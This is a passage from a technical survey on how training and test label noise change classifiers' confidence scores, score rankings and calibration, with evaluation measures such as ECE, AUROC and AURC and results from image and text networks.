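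How often this matters depends on how many inputs are near-ties. Zhu and colleagues studied the noisiest version of CIFAR-10N, in which 40% of the human labels are wrong. They trained one simple classifier on the clean labels and another on the noisy labels, using the same image features for both. From the two sets of predictions, they estimate that the best decision changes for at most about 4% of images. This is reassuring for accuracy, but it does not show whether the remaining images keep their order.

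### Noise that varies from input to input

The noise rate in the condition of Zhu and colleagues may vary between inputs. The answer to each input then stays the same, but comparisons between inputs can break. The main results on this are for two classes and come from Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*. Let f(x) be the chance that the label of input x is flipped, whichever class it belongs to, and let f(x) be below one half. Then

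q − 1/2 = (1 − 2f(x)) (p − 1/2)

The noise moves each probability towards 1/2 but never past it, so decisions made at a threshold of 1/2 stay the same, while those made at any other threshold can change. A clean threshold of 0.90 corresponds to 0.90 for inputs whose labels are always right, but to 0.74 for inputs whose labels are wrong 20% of the time. A user who wants to accept the same answers as before would need a different threshold for each noise level.

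The scores no longer rank cases correctly if clear cases are mislabelled more often than doubtful ones. Menon and colleagues give the example f = p/2, in which the clearest positive cases have the most label errors. The reported probability is then p(3/2 − p), which peaks at p = 0.75. A case with a clean probability of 0.75 gets 0.56, one with 0.95 gets 0.52, and the score approaches 0.50 as the clean probability approaches 1.

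The opposite pattern, in which noise grows towards the class boundary, is safe. Suppose the flip rate is 40% at the boundary and falls in a straight line to zero for certain cases:

| Clean probability | Flip rate | Reported, boundary noise | Reported, constant 20% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 4% | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| 0.70 | 24% | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| 0.55 | 36% | 0.51 | 0.53 |

The order stays the same, and the gap between the top two rows widens from 25 points to 31. Constant noise would have narrowed it to 15. Berthon and colleagues call boundary noise a reasonable model of human annotators, who make more mistakes on harder examples.

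Menon and colleagues prove a more general version, in which the two classes can have different flip rates, under three conditions. First, the rates must depend on the input only through a score that ranks inputs in the same order as the clean probability. Second, neither rate may rise with distance from the boundary. Third, the rate for positives minus the rate for negatives must not increase as the clean probability of the positive class increases. Without the third condition, the ranking can change. Suppose annotators mislabel 40% of the negatives on the negative side of the boundary and make no other errors. An input with a 0.40 probability of being positive then has a 0.64 probability of being labelled positive, which ranks it above an input whose probability stays at 0.60.

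Under these conditions, a learner that ranks well on noisy labels also ranks well on clean ones. Menon and colleagues show that if the two classes are equally common before and after the noise, and the average of their flip rates is at most 30% at every input, a learner whose AUC is one point below the best possible on noisy labels is at most 2.5 points below the best possible on clean ones.

These results concern the ranking of positives above negatives. For confidence scores to keep their order, the noise also has to fall off in the same way on both sides of the boundary. If 30% of labels are flipped on the positive side and 10% on the negative side, a positive with a clean score of 0.95 drops to 0.68, while a negative with a clean score of 0.80 drops only to 0.74. The probability of being positive still ranks the two correctly, at 0.68 against 0.26, but the order of their confidence scores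 has reversed.

The theorem of Menon and colleagues covers two classes, but part of the argument extends to N classes. It applies if the wrong labels at each input are equally likely, and the noise rate depends only on the clean top probability and never rises with it. A more confident input then has a top probability further from 1/N, and noise shrinks that gap by no larger a proportion, so the input remains more confident. This guarantee does not cover human errors that favour particular wrong classes.

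### Why finite data can still erode separation

All of these results apply to a learner that knows the exact frequencies of the recorded labels. A real learner has to estimate them, and label noise makes those estimates less reliable while also moving the correct values closer together.

Suppose a learner scores two kinds of image by counting labels among 100 examples of each, and the clean probabilities are 0.95 and 0.90. With clean labels, the two counts fall in the right order about 91% of the time. With ten classes and 20% symmetric noise, the correct scores are 0.76 and 0.72, and the counts fall in the right order only about 74% of the time. The learner would need about 460 examples of each kind to get back to 91%. The correct scores keep their order under this noise, but the gap between them shrinks from 5 points to 4, and scores near 0.75 are harder to estimate than scores near 1.

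Zhu and colleagues generalise this for decisions. They define the *relative signal strength* of an input by comparing the lead of its most likely class before and after the noise. Under symmetric noise, it equals λ. The part of their error bound that depends on the amount of data is proportional to 1/(λ√n), where n is the number of examples. With ten classes and 80% noise, 1/λ is 9, so bringing this part of the bound back to its noise-free value takes 81 times as many examples.

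Ranking follows the same pattern. *Learning Only from Relevant Keywords and Unlabeled Documents* (2019) trains a model to rank relevant documents above irrelevant ones using unreliable labels. If 80% of the documents labelled "relevant" and 20% of those labelled "irrelevant" are actually relevant, the difference is 0.6. The bound on the ranking error is then 1/0.6, or about 1.7, times the bound on the error measured with the unreliable labels.

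The loss can be large in practice. Menon and colleagues trained two simple models to tell handwritten sixes from sevens. They first removed difficult digits so that a straight boundary separated the classes perfectly, then flipped labels more often near the boundary. An ideal learner would make no mistakes at any of their noise levels. Ordinary regularised least squares reached 94.5% accuracy on clean test digits with 30% of labels flipped, and 68.7% with 45% flipped. The Isotron, an algorithm that learns an increasing curve along with the boundary, did better, at 95.7% and 80.9%.

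*Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020) draws the same distinction. If the noise is diagonally dominant and a perfect classifier exists, that classifier also has the highest possible accuracy on the noisy labels. According to the paper, this does not guarantee good results from a finite noisy sample.

Training itself can also damage the ranking. In label smoothing, the target for each example is a mixture of its label and an equal share for every class. Redrawing a share ρ of the labels uniformly from all N classes gives the same target on average, so the ideal learner is the same in both cases and keeps the order. But *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification* (2024) finds that networks trained with smoothing are worse at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones. It attributes this to the training updates,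 which push the largest logit down less when the answer is more likely to be wrong, leaving mistakes with too much confidence. Label noise may have a similar effect because its average target is the same, although each noisy example has one fixed label that a network can also memorise.

### A list of requirements

The scores should also be calibrated, but this requirement needs to specify whether they should match the recorded labels or the true ones, because the ideal learner is calibrated only to the recorded labels. Olmin and Lindsten show that changing the loss doesn't guarantee calibration, because the optimum of a noise-robust loss such as the mean absolute error isn't calibrated even with clean labels.

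The other requirement is that scores shouldn't fall for classes that the noise doesn't affect. If every example of class i has the correct label, its reported probability is

q_i = p_i + Σ_{j≠i} p_j T_ji

This is never below p_i. With Gala's matrix, if an image is 60% likely to be a rock and 40% likely to be a dock, its score for "rock" rises to 0.76. If a trained network's scores for clear pictures of rocks fall as much as its scores for docks, the network has spread the noise from one class to another. A test with symmetric noise cannot detect this failure, because symmetric noise affects every class.

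The table shows whether each requirement holds for the ideal learner, judged on clean test labels unless the requirement names the recorded ones. A network trained on finite data is not guaranteed to meet any of them. Label noise should also raise data uncertainty rather than model uncertainty, but a single confidence score cannot show which has risen.

| Requirement | Symmetric noise, e below (N − 1)/N | Other noise |
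|---|---|---|
| Same decisions | Guaranteed | Conditional: guaranteed if the noise is symmetric at each input, or if it is diagonally dominant and no input is ambiguous |
| Same order of scores | Guaranteed for the largest probability and the margin, not for entropy or energy | Conditional: holds for the largest probability if the noise is symmetric at each input and its rate never rises with the clean score |
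| Same separation (AUROC) | Guaranteed for the largest probability and the margin | Conditional: guaranteed if the decisions and the order both survive |
| Calibration to the recorded labels | Guaranteed | Guaranteed |
| Calibration to the true labels | Only desirable: requires knowledge of the noise | Only desirable: requires knowledge of the noise |
| No fall for unaffected classes | Does not apply | Guaranteed for classes whose own labels are all correct |

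## How to measure the shift and the separation

Only an experiment can show whether a trained network meets these requirements. The standard test compares models trained on clean labels with models trained on noisy ones. It leaves many choices to the experimenter, and a poor choice can hide a real change in the scores or produce a spurious one.

### A protocol

1. Train at least five reference models on clean labels, each with a different random seed. The seed determines the network's starting weights and the order in which it sees the examples.
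2. Corrupt the training labels at several rates, such as 5%, 10%, 20% and 40%, using symmetric noise and at least one class-dependent pattern. Include real human errors if the dataset has them, as CIFAR-10N does. Record the share of labels that are actually wrong.
3. For each type and rate, draw the noise several times with different seeds, and train a model on each draw with the same settings as the reference models.
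4. Fix the length of training in advance, and save the outputs at several points along the way, since memorisation late in training can push confidence back up.
5. Run every model on the same test set with clean labels. Save all the logits for every item, before any adjustment of the probabilities.
6. Plot the scores of correct and incorrect answers as two separate histograms.

The saved logits can be used later to compare the largest probability with the margin, entropy or energy. Each histogram should show percentages of its own group, because a model with 95% accuracy gives 19 correct answers for every mistake, and the mistakes would barely be visible if both groups were plotted as counts.

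### Measuring the fall in confidence

The simplest measure is mean confidence, calculated separately for correct and incorrect answers. An overall mean can fall just because accuracy falls. Suppose a model's confidence averages 0.95 on correct answers and 0.65 on mistakes. If accuracy drops from 95% to 85% and both averages stay the same, the overall mean still falls from 0.935 to 0.905.

Plotting each item's score against its score from the reference models shows how the shift varies across scores. Under symmetric noise, an ideal learner's points lie on a straight line with slope λ, while a network that lowered all its scores by the same amount would produce a slope of 1. The reference scores should be averaged over several clean runs, because random variation between runs flattens the slope.

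The *signed confidence gap* is mean confidence minus accuracy. It is positive for an over-confident model and negative for an under-confident one, but over-confidence in one part of the scale can cancel under-confidence in another. The *expected calibration error* (ECE) avoids this by sorting the answers into bins of similar confidence and comparing the two quantities in each bin:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) |acc_b − conf_b|

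Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, n is the total, and acc_b and conf_b are the bin's accuracy and mean confidence. The result depends on how the answers are binned. Valdenegro-Toro notes that too few bins make the picture too smooth and too many leave some bins empty, and gives the square root of n as a common rule of thumb for the number of bins. Most answers of a well-trained model fall into the top few equal-width bins, so Penso prefers the adaptive version, adaECE, in which every bin holds the same number of answers.

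ECE drops the sign of the error, which is a serious drawback when studying label noise. Consider a classifier with ten classes that is always 91% accurate and, for simplicity, gives all its answers the same score. On clean labels it is over-confident, with a score of 0.96. If symmetric noise lowers that score as the formula predicts, the results are:

| Noise rate | Confidence | Accuracy | Signed gap (points) | ECE (points) |
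|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.96 | 0.91 | +5 | 5 |
| 5% | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.86 | 0.91 | −5 | 5 |
| 20% | 0.77 | 0.91 | −14 | 14 |

Between 0% and 10% noise, confidence falls by ten points and ECE does not change, as nearly happened with Khan and Misri's text classifier. ECE is lower at 5% noise because the fall in confidence offsets the model's original overconfidence, not because wrong labels have improved it. Every report of ECE should therefore include the signed gap between confidence and accuracy.

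### Measuring separation

AUROC is the fraction of pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer in which the correct answer has the higher confidence score, with ties counting as half. Suppose three correct answers have scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two incorrect answers have scores of 0.7 and 0.3. The correct answer has the higher score in five of the six pairs, so AUROC is 0.83.

AUROC can't detect a fall in confidence that leaves the ranking unchanged. It also doesn't measure accuracy or show whether the mistakes that outrank correct answers are near the top of the ranking or in the middle. It is imprecise for an accurate model, because 1,000 test items at 95% accuracy contain only 50 mistakes.

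The *risk-coverage curve* plots selective risk, the error rate among accepted answers, against coverage, the share of answers accepted, when the most confident answers are accepted first. In the example, the five answers in order of confidence are right, right, wrong, right and wrong. Accepting them one at a time gives selective risks of 0, 0, 1/3, 1/4 and 2/5. The area under the curve, or AURC, is the average of these risks, as *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) explains. Here it is 0.20, and lower is better.

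AURC depends on accuracy as well as ranking. With two mistakes in five answers, even a perfect ranking scores 0.13, so a rise in AURC after adding label noise may mean only that the model makes more mistakes. AURC also gives great weight to mistakes near the top of the ranking, because they enter the average at almost every coverage level. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) compares two confidence methods on CIFAR-10. One had better accuracy and AUROC but worse AURC, because it made a few very confident mistakes. Those mistakes were on images that were ambiguous or had wrong labels in the test set, so AURC may amplify the effect of label errors.

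Traub and colleagues propose dividing the number of accepted mistakes by the number of all answers, not just the accepted ones. The area under this curve, AUGRC, has a simple formula, where A is accuracy:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) A (1 − A) + (1 − A)²/2

AUGRC is half the chance that two randomly drawn answers are both wrong, or that only one is wrong and it has the higher score. It therefore depends on accuracy as well as on how well the scores separate right from wrong answers, which AUROC measures. If AUROC stays at 0.90 while accuracy falls from 95% to 85%, AUGRC rises from 0.006 to 0.024.

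*Histogram overlap* measures how much the two histograms have in common. It is the sum, over all bins, of the smaller of the two groups' percentages. If 10%, 30% and 60% of the correct answers fall in the low, middle and high bins, and 50%, 30% and 20% of the mistakes do, the overlap is 10 + 30 + 20 = 60%. Identical histograms overlap by 100%. Overlap doesn't show which group has the higher scores, so it would also be zero if every mistake scored higher than every correct answer. With fixed bins, it can also rise when noise squeezes the scores into a narrower range without changing their ranking. At 80% symmetric noise with ten classes, an ideal learner's scores all lie between 0.10 and 0.20, so with bins 0.1 wide the overlap would be close to 100%. Bins that each hold the same number of answers, counting both groups together, avoid this problem.

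Calibration measures can't replace any of these. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* that many popular methods for improving calibration made correct and incorrect answers harder to tell apart.

### What else can change the results

Label noise changes which answers a model gets wrong, and that alone can change AUROC. AUROC is the average, over all mistakes, of the share of correct answers that score higher than that mistake. Suppose the reference model makes 50 mistakes, and the average is 0.85. The model trained on noisy labels makes the same 50 mistakes, with the same average. It also makes 50 new ones on borderline images, where its scores are low. If the average for the new mistakes is 0.95, AUROC rises from 0.85 to 0.90. The rise comes entirely from the new mistakes, because the scores separate the original 50 from correct answers no better than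 before.

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, describe this problem for any method that alters the classifier, since each altered classifier in effect creates its own test set. Their solution was AURC, which also penalises the additional mistakes. AURC suits a choice between complete systems, but it doesn't show whether label noise damaged the ranking itself. To test that, AUROC should be computed only on the items that both models get right and the items that both get wrong, so that the two models' scores are compared on identical groups. This leaves out the items on which the models disagree, many of which are close to a decision boundary, so the restricted AUROC should be reported alongside the ordinary one.

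Two models trained on the same clean labels will also disagree on some items. Valdenegro-Toro points out that retraining a network from different starting weights changes its model uncertainty. Five reference models give ten pairs, and the differences within those pairs show how much each measure varies without label noise. If AUROC differs by 0.02 between clean runs, a difference of 0.02 between a clean and a noisy run is not evidence of damage.

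The test set is another source of random variation. Traub and colleagues estimated this variation by bootstrapping. They drew 500 random samples from the test set, with replacement, each as large as the original, and recalculated the measures on each. This shows how much a result depends on the particular test items. It doesn't measure variation between noise draws or training runs, which can be estimated only with more training runs.

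Label noise can also affect the scores after training. Many systems adjust their probabilities using a held-out set of labelled examples, often by temperature scaling. If that set contains wrong labels, the model's accuracy on it looks too low, and the adjustment lowers the scores to match. In Penso, a network trained on correctly labelled images of skin lesions had an adaECE of 3.5% before any adjustment, and 18.8% after temperature scaling on a set in which 20% of the labels were wrong. If an experiment reported only adjusted scores, the increase would look like an effect of noisy training labels.

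Khan and Misri acknowledge that their runs cannot separate the two effects. Researchers can separate them by training one model on clean labels and another on noisy labels, then adjusting each model once with clean labels and once with noisy ones. Early stopping needs the same care, because if the researcher picks the stopping point by accuracy on noisy held-out labels, those labels also influence the final model.

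### When the test labels are noisy

Clean test labels are not always available, and even standard test sets contain errors. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller) estimates the error rates in ten widely used datasets. An algorithm flagged labels that disagreed with a model's predictions. Five people then reviewed each flagged example (or, for two very large datasets, each one in a random sample), and a label counted as wrong if fewer than three of them agreed with it. Reviewers confirmed about half of the suspected errors. The estimated error rate averaged 3.3%, and ranged from 0.15% for MNIST to about 10% for QuickDraw, a collection of sketches. It was 0.54% for CIFAR-10 and 5.8% for the ImageNet validation set. These are lower bounds, because nobody checked the examples that the algorithm had not flagged.

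To see what such errors do to the measures, take a model with ten classes, a true accuracy of 0.90 and a true AUROC of 0.90. Suppose that symmetric noise has made 20% of the test labels wrong. The derivation assumes that the label errors are independent of the model's answer and its score, given the true class. Out of 1,000 answers:

| | Count as right | Count as wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
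| Really right | 720 | 180 | 900 |
| Really wrong | 2 | 98 | 100 |
| Total | 722 | 278 | 1,000 |

Under Penso's formula, 80% of the right answers and about 2% (0.2/9) of the wrong ones count as correct, so measured accuracy is about 0.72.

The effect on AUROC is more severe, because 180 of the 278 answers that count as wrong, or 65%, are really right. To compute the measured AUROC, take a random answer that counts as right and a random one that counts as wrong. In about 65% of such pairs both answers are really right, so the first has the higher score only half the time. In almost all the others, a right answer meets a wrong one, and the right one has the higher score with probability 0.90. The result is

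0.65 × 0.5 + 0.35 × 0.90 ≈ 0.64

Even a perfect score, with a true AUROC of 1, would measure only 0.67.

For the general formula, let α be the share of really wrong answers among those that count as right, and β the share of really right answers among those that count as wrong. Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, prove that for any two groups mixed in this way,

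measured AUROC = (1 − α − β) × true AUROC + (α + β)/2

Reversing the calculation takes three steps, where Ã is the measured accuracy.

1. Recover the true accuracy: A = (Ã − e/(N − 1)) / (1 − e − e/(N − 1)). In the example, (0.722 − 0.022)/0.778 = 0.90.
2. Calculate the two shares: α = (1 − A)e/((N − 1)Ã), here 0.003, and β = eA/(1 − Ã), here 0.648.
3. Recover the true AUROC: (measured AUROC − (α + β)/2) / (1 − α − β). In the example, (0.640 − 0.326)/0.349 = 0.90.

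The last step divides by 0.349, so it nearly triples any sampling error in the measured AUROC.

α and β are the same for all scores computed on the same set of answers, such as the largest probability and the margin. The score with the highest measured AUROC is therefore also the best on clean labels, apart from sampling error. This doesn't hold for two models with different accuracies. A model with 95% accuracy and the same true AUROC of 0.90 would have a measured AUROC of only 0.58, because an even larger share of the answers marked wrong are actually right. Uncorrected test labels would therefore make the more accurate model look worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

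Even low rates of label error in the test set can lower the measured AUROC. If the errors in CIFAR-10's test set were random, a model with 95% accuracy and a true AUROC of 0.90 would have a measured AUROC of 0.86. With 90% accuracy and ImageNet's label error rate of about 6%, the measured AUROC would be 0.76.

Real label errors are not random, however, and they can break the independence assumption in two ways. First, images that are hard for the model may also be hard for annotators. Correct predictions that count as wrong because of a bad label will then tend to have low scores, so the measured AUROC falls by less than the formula predicts, and the corrected value is too high. Second, a model may learn to repeat the annotators' mistakes. Northcutt and colleagues compared 34 ImageNet models on images whose original labels were wrong. The models that agreed most with the original labels agreed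 least with the corrected ones, and larger models reproduced systematic label errors more than smaller ones did. Such models' wrong predictions match wrong labels, and so count as right, far more often than the formula assumes.

### Correcting the calibration error

The confidence in each bin doesn't depend on the test labels, so only the accuracy needs correcting. Penso's Noisy-adaECE applies the accuracy formula bin by bin. With m equally filled bins, and Ã_b as the measured accuracy in bin b,

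Noisy-adaECE = (1/m) Σ_b |(Ã_b − e/(N − 1)) / (1 − e − e/(N − 1)) − conf_b|

Suppose a bin has a mean confidence of 0.95 and a measured accuracy of 0.72, again with ten classes and 20% noise. The corrected accuracy is 0.90, so the model is over-confident by 5 points, rather than the 23 points implied by the measured accuracy. The correction requires only the expected number of wrong labels in each bin, not which labels are wrong. For class-dependent noise, Penso tabulates the model's predictions against the recorded labels in each bin, as shares of that bin's total, and multiplies the table by the inverse of the transition matrix T. The diagonal of the resulting table sums to the corrected accuracy. Researchers can also use the corrected error as a target when recalibrating a model.

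Hanada and Futami develop a similar estimator for two classes and several annotators. If an annotator answers "positive" for a share a of the true negatives and a share b of the true positives, their estimator replaces the annotator's label L (1 for positive, 0 for negative) with (L − a)/(b − a). With a = 0.1 and b = 0.8, a positive label counts as 1.29 and a negative one as −0.14. These values average 1 over true positives and 0 over true negatives, so their mean in each bin estimates the true share of positives. Hanada and Futami bound the error of the resulting ECE by the sum of three terms, which come from grouping different scores into one bin, from the limited number of test examples, and from errors in the estimates of a and b. The third term would disappear if a and b were known.

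Both estimators assume that the error rate is the same at every confidence level. Suppose that 10% of labels are wrong in a high-confidence bin and 40% in a low-confidence one, and that the true accuracies are 0.98 and 0.70. A correction that uses 20% for both gives 1.11 and 0.53. An accuracy of 1.11 is impossible, so it reveals a problem if the bin is too large for chance to explain the excess. Penso's recalibration procedure limits corrected accuracies to the range from 0 to 1, so researchers who use it should inspect the values before that step. The second value looks plausible but is 17 points too low, and would make a well-calibrated model seem badly over-confident.

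Relabelling a random sample of the test set avoids the assumption if the annotators are reliable and do not see the model's answers. It also needs fewer examples. At a true accuracy of 0.90, with ten classes and 20% noise, 1,000 clean labels give as precise an estimate of accuracy as about 3,700 noisy labels after correction.

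## What trained networks do

Unlike an ideal learner, which reports one fixed set of probabilities, a real network reaches its scores through thousands of small adjustments. The effect of wrong labels changes during this process. Early in training, they mostly lower confidence. Later, once the network has fitted them, they mostly lower accuracy, and the network can give high scores to wrong predictions.

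### Shared patterns first, wrong labels later

Pan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking*, followed a network while it trained on the noisiest version of CIFAR-10N, in which 40% of the human labels are wrong. For photographs of cats that annotators had labelled "dog", the network's probability for "cat" rose slightly faster early in training than its probability for "dog". The probability for "dog" became the higher of the two only later.

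In their explanation, each training step adjusts the network to reduce the loss on a small batch of examples. Correctly labelled cats look alike and share a label, so the adjustments that lower their losses are similar and add up. The mislabelled cats are fewer and have several different wrong labels, so their adjustments partly cancel out. The probability of "cat" therefore rises on all cats, including the mislabelled ones. This explanation requires the true label to be more common than any particular wrong one.

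The balance shifts because examples lose influence as the network fits them. Under cross-entropy, the gradient that raises the logit of an example's recorded label has size 1 − p_y, where p_y is the probability the network already gives that label. The size is 0.05 for a correctly labelled cat with p_y = 0.95 and 0.98 for a mislabelled one with p_y = 0.02. Among 100 such cats, 20 of them mislabelled, the gradient sizes add up to 4 for the correct labels and 19.6 for the wrong ones.

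The network's scores depend on whether it can distinguish the mislabelled cats from the others. If it cannot, it gives all of them the same probability s for "cat". When the wrong labels are all "dog", the right labels push s up in proportion to 0.8(1 − s), and the wrong labels push it down in proportion to 0.2s. These effects balance at s = 0.8, the ideal learner's score. But a large network can also learn to recognise individual photographs, perhaps by an unusual background. It can then fit each label separately, and the probability it gives to every recorded label can approach 1.

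Li and colleagues measured how far this memorisation goes. They fine-tuned an image network, already trained on ImageNet, for 40 epochs (passes through the training set). They then counted how often its predictions disagreed with the recorded labels of 5,000 training images:

| Training labels | Wrong labels | Disagreement after 2 epochs | Disagreement after 40 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, clean | 0% | 1.1% | 0.0% |
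| CIFAR-10, symmetric noise | 20.3% | 22.0% | 0.2% |
| CIFAR-10N, human errors | 39.4% | 39.5% | 0.6% |
| CIFAR-10, symmetric noise | 58.4% | 61.0% | 1.9% |

After two epochs, the network's predictions disagreed with about as many labels as were wrong, but after 40 epochs they matched nearly all of the labels. The network's self-confidence, the probability it assigned to the recorded label, also became much less useful for finding wrong labels. On the human labels, the chance that a wrong label had lower self-confidence than a correct one fell from 98% to 76%.

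Language models can lose even more of this signal. Li and colleagues fine-tuned three of them, including the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3, on news-topic data with human label errors. They also fine-tuned two of the three on other text tasks with 40% symmetric noise. They tested five standard scores for spotting wrong labels, including the loss, which ranks labels exactly as self-confidence does. Each score's average AUROC across nine combinations of model and task was between 0.53 and 0.58, barely better than chance.

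These measurements are from training examples, but the memorised labels also hurt predictions on new images. When Li and colleagues removed the examples their method had flagged and retrained on the rest, test accuracy at 60% symmetric noise rose by 28 to 47 points. Removing the same number of examples at random hardly changed accuracy.

### Why stopping early gives low scores

With ten classes, an untrained network gives each class a probability of about 0.10. As it learns the shared patterns, its score for a clear photograph of a cat rises towards the ideal learner's value of 0.80 under 20% symmetric noise. If training stops there, most of the network's answers are right, but its scores understate how often they match the true labels. If training continues until the network has fitted every label, its confidence should keep rising towards 100%. Zhao and colleagues expect this on new inputs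 too, but they did not measure it with noisy labels.

In practice, people often stop training early in effect, by keeping the version of the network with the best validation accuracy. When Zhao and colleagues gave every label in CIFAR-100 a 30% chance of corruption, validation accuracy peaked at epoch 61 of 200, compared with epoch 172 for clean labels. Comparing the two best versions therefore mixes two causes of low confidence. The wrong labels lower the scores, and the network trained on them has also had about a third as much training, which could make its logits smaller even without noise.

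Khan and Misri show that longer training can by itself raise ECE considerably. They fine-tuned their text classifier on 143 correctly labelled texts, once for 4 epochs and once for 54. Accuracy rose from 74.3% to 76.2%, but ECE tripled, from 6.7% to 20.6%. With 564 texts, going from 4 epochs to 20 raised ECE from 5.3% to 13.1%.

### The fall in a text classifier

Khan and Misri's label-noise runs all lasted four epochs, so they cover the earlier stage of training. Their model, Laya, is an encoder with about 395 million parameters. It takes a message and a question, such as which department should handle a ticket, and returns a probability for each named option. A large language model generated the 2,818 training texts and the 1,065 test items, and a text stayed in the dataset only if the same model picked the intended answer when given the text again.

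The table gives their results on the clean test labels. The mean confidence is the accuracy plus the signed gap, and it can be compared with the formula for an ideal learner.

| Training labels | Accuracy | ECE | Signed gap (points) | Mean confidence | Predicted from 93.5% | Predicted from 86.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 86.9% | 7.0% | +6.6 | 93.5% | – | – |
| 10% symmetric | 86.7% | 6.4% | −4.6 | 82.1% | 85% | 79% |
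| 20% symmetric | 83.5% | 13.1% | −12.3 | 71.2% | 75–76% | 70–71% |
| 40% symmetric | 78.1% | 24.4% | −24.3 | 53.8% | 57–58% | 53–55% |
| 20% confusable pairs | 79.4% | 8.9% | −7.2 | 72.2% | 75–77% | 70–73% |

The predictions use the actual share of wrong labels, which was 9.3%, 19.4% and 39.1% at the three nominal rates. For symmetric noise, the ranges cover questions with 3 to 12 options. For confusable pairs, where every wrong label for an option is the same other option, the ranges allow for wrong labels that happen to favour the predicted answer.

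The first set of predictions starts from the clean models' mean confidence and is 3 to 5 points too high, as expected given that those models were over-confident by 6.6 points. The second set starts from their accuracy, which would equal their mean confidence if there were no overall gap between the two. At 20% and 40% noise, the measured values are within about a point of this second set of predictions or inside their range. At 10% noise, the measured value lies between the two sets of predictions.

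The formula predicts mean confidence well here, but training may not fully explain the match. In the noisy runs, Khan and Misri's program also used partly wrong labels to fit the temperatures that rescale the network's scores. This rescaling alone could have moved mean confidence towards the predicted values, even if the network's raw scores had fallen less.

Training with 40% label noise lowered the model's mean confidence to 53.8%, although its accuracy on the true labels was 78.1%. If the test labels had contained the same noise, its measured accuracy would have been 48% to 52%. The model was therefore under-confident by 24 points about the true labels and over-confident by a few points about the noisy ones. This fits the finding of Zhang and colleagues that networks tend to overshoot the probabilities of the noisy labels.

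At 10% label noise, mean confidence fell by 11 points, while accuracy fell by only 0.2 points (95% interval from a 1.7-point loss to a 1.4-point gain). Expected calibration error (ECE) also changed little, so someone who checked only accuracy and ECE would probably have missed the drop in confidence.

The two runs with 20% noise had nearly the same mean confidence, 71.2% and 72.2%. The signed gap was smaller with confusable pairs only because the model made more mistakes, which brought its accuracy closer to its low confidence. A lower ECE can be misleading for the same reason. Halving the training rows at 20% symmetric noise lowered ECE from 13.1% to 7.4%, but it also lowered accuracy, to 79.7%.

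Each noisy result comes from a single training run. The four clean runs had ECEs between 6.6% and 7.3%, so random variation is unlikely to explain the large gaps at 20% and 40% noise, but nobody has measured how much the noisy runs would vary. The "clean" labels are a language model's judgments, and a model from another family disagreed with 3.5% of them on the test set. Human annotators make different errors, which tend to concentrate on difficult examples, and Khan and Misri warn that their results do not cover such errors.

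### Noise in half of the classes

Zhao and colleagues had already found under-confidence in image classifiers in 2020. They corrupted the labels of 50 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100. Each label in those classes had a 30% chance of being redrawn from all 100 classes, so about 29.7% of them were wrong. They trained one network on all the classes together, so the noisy and clean classes had the same amount of training, which avoided the problem of different stopping times.

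| Classes | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Signed gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy labels | 68.9% | 62.7% | −6.2 |
| Clean labels | 76.8% | 78.1% | +1.3 |

These are the network's unadjusted scores. The network was under-confident only on the classes with noisy labels, as theory predicts. It was slightly over-confident on the clean classes, so any effect of the noise on them was too small to make it under-confident there. We can't tell whether the noise lowered the clean classes' scores at all without the same figures from a network trained entirely on clean labels.

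Confidence on the noisy classes probably fell less than the formula predicts. If the two halves were equally difficult, the clean classes' confidence of 78% would imply about 55% for the noisy ones, but the network's confidence on them was 63%. The network may have started to memorise some of the wrong labels, or it may simply have been over-confident, as image networks usually are. The halves may also differ in difficulty.

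Pooling the classes would hide most of this. The average of the two gaps is only −2.5 points, and the ECE of the whole model was 3.8%. A single temperature cannot fix gaps with opposite signs, so Zhao and colleagues fit a separate temperature for each predicted class.

A second experiment shows that a wrong label does more than waste a training example. Zhao and colleagues kept only a tenth of the training images in 50 classes, all correctly labelled. On those classes, accuracy dropped to 39.6% and mean confidence was 72.8%. Having too few examples therefore made the network over-confident by 33 points, whereas wrong labels made it under-confident. Nothing in the training data indicates that images are missing, but conflicting labels on similar images lower the network's scores directly.

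### When wrong labels spread to new inputs

In *Distributional Generalization*, Nakkiran and Bansal (2020) studied the later stage, after a network has fitted every training label. They sorted the CIFAR-10 photographs into two classes, animals and objects, and labelled 30% of the cats as objects. Since cats are a tenth of the images, only 3% of all labels were wrong. An ideal learner would have classified every cat as an animal, because 70% of cats still had that label. The trained network classified about 30% of the test cats as objects and the other animals much as before, although the training labels did not identify which animals were cats.

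Nakkiran and Bansal then varied the noise rate in a similar experiment with the ten original classes, moving labels from one class to another. An ideal learner would never predict the wrong class while the noise rate was below 50%, and would always predict it once the rate was above 50%. The network's errors instead rose almost in step with the noise rate. When they moved labels between all ten classes in a random pattern, the test errors had much the same pattern.

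A classifier that copies the label of the most similar training example would behave this way. If 30% of the cats in the training data have the wrong label, a new cat has about a 30% chance of most resembling one of them and getting the wrong label too. Nakkiran and Bansal prove a version of their result for such nearest-neighbour classifiers, and they see similar behaviour in decision trees. The effect did not appear in a simpler network that could not tell cats from dogs, or in a network whose training was stopped early.

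They recorded only the answers, not the confidence scores. If the scores do approach 1 after memorisation, as Zhao and colleagues argue, test cats would compare as follows:

| | Ideal learner | Network after memorisation |
|---|---|---|
| Cats called "animal" | 100% | 70% |
| Mean probability of "animal" | 0.70 | about 0.70 |
| Mean confidence in the answer | 0.70 | close to 1 |
| Signed gap (points) | −30 | about +30 |

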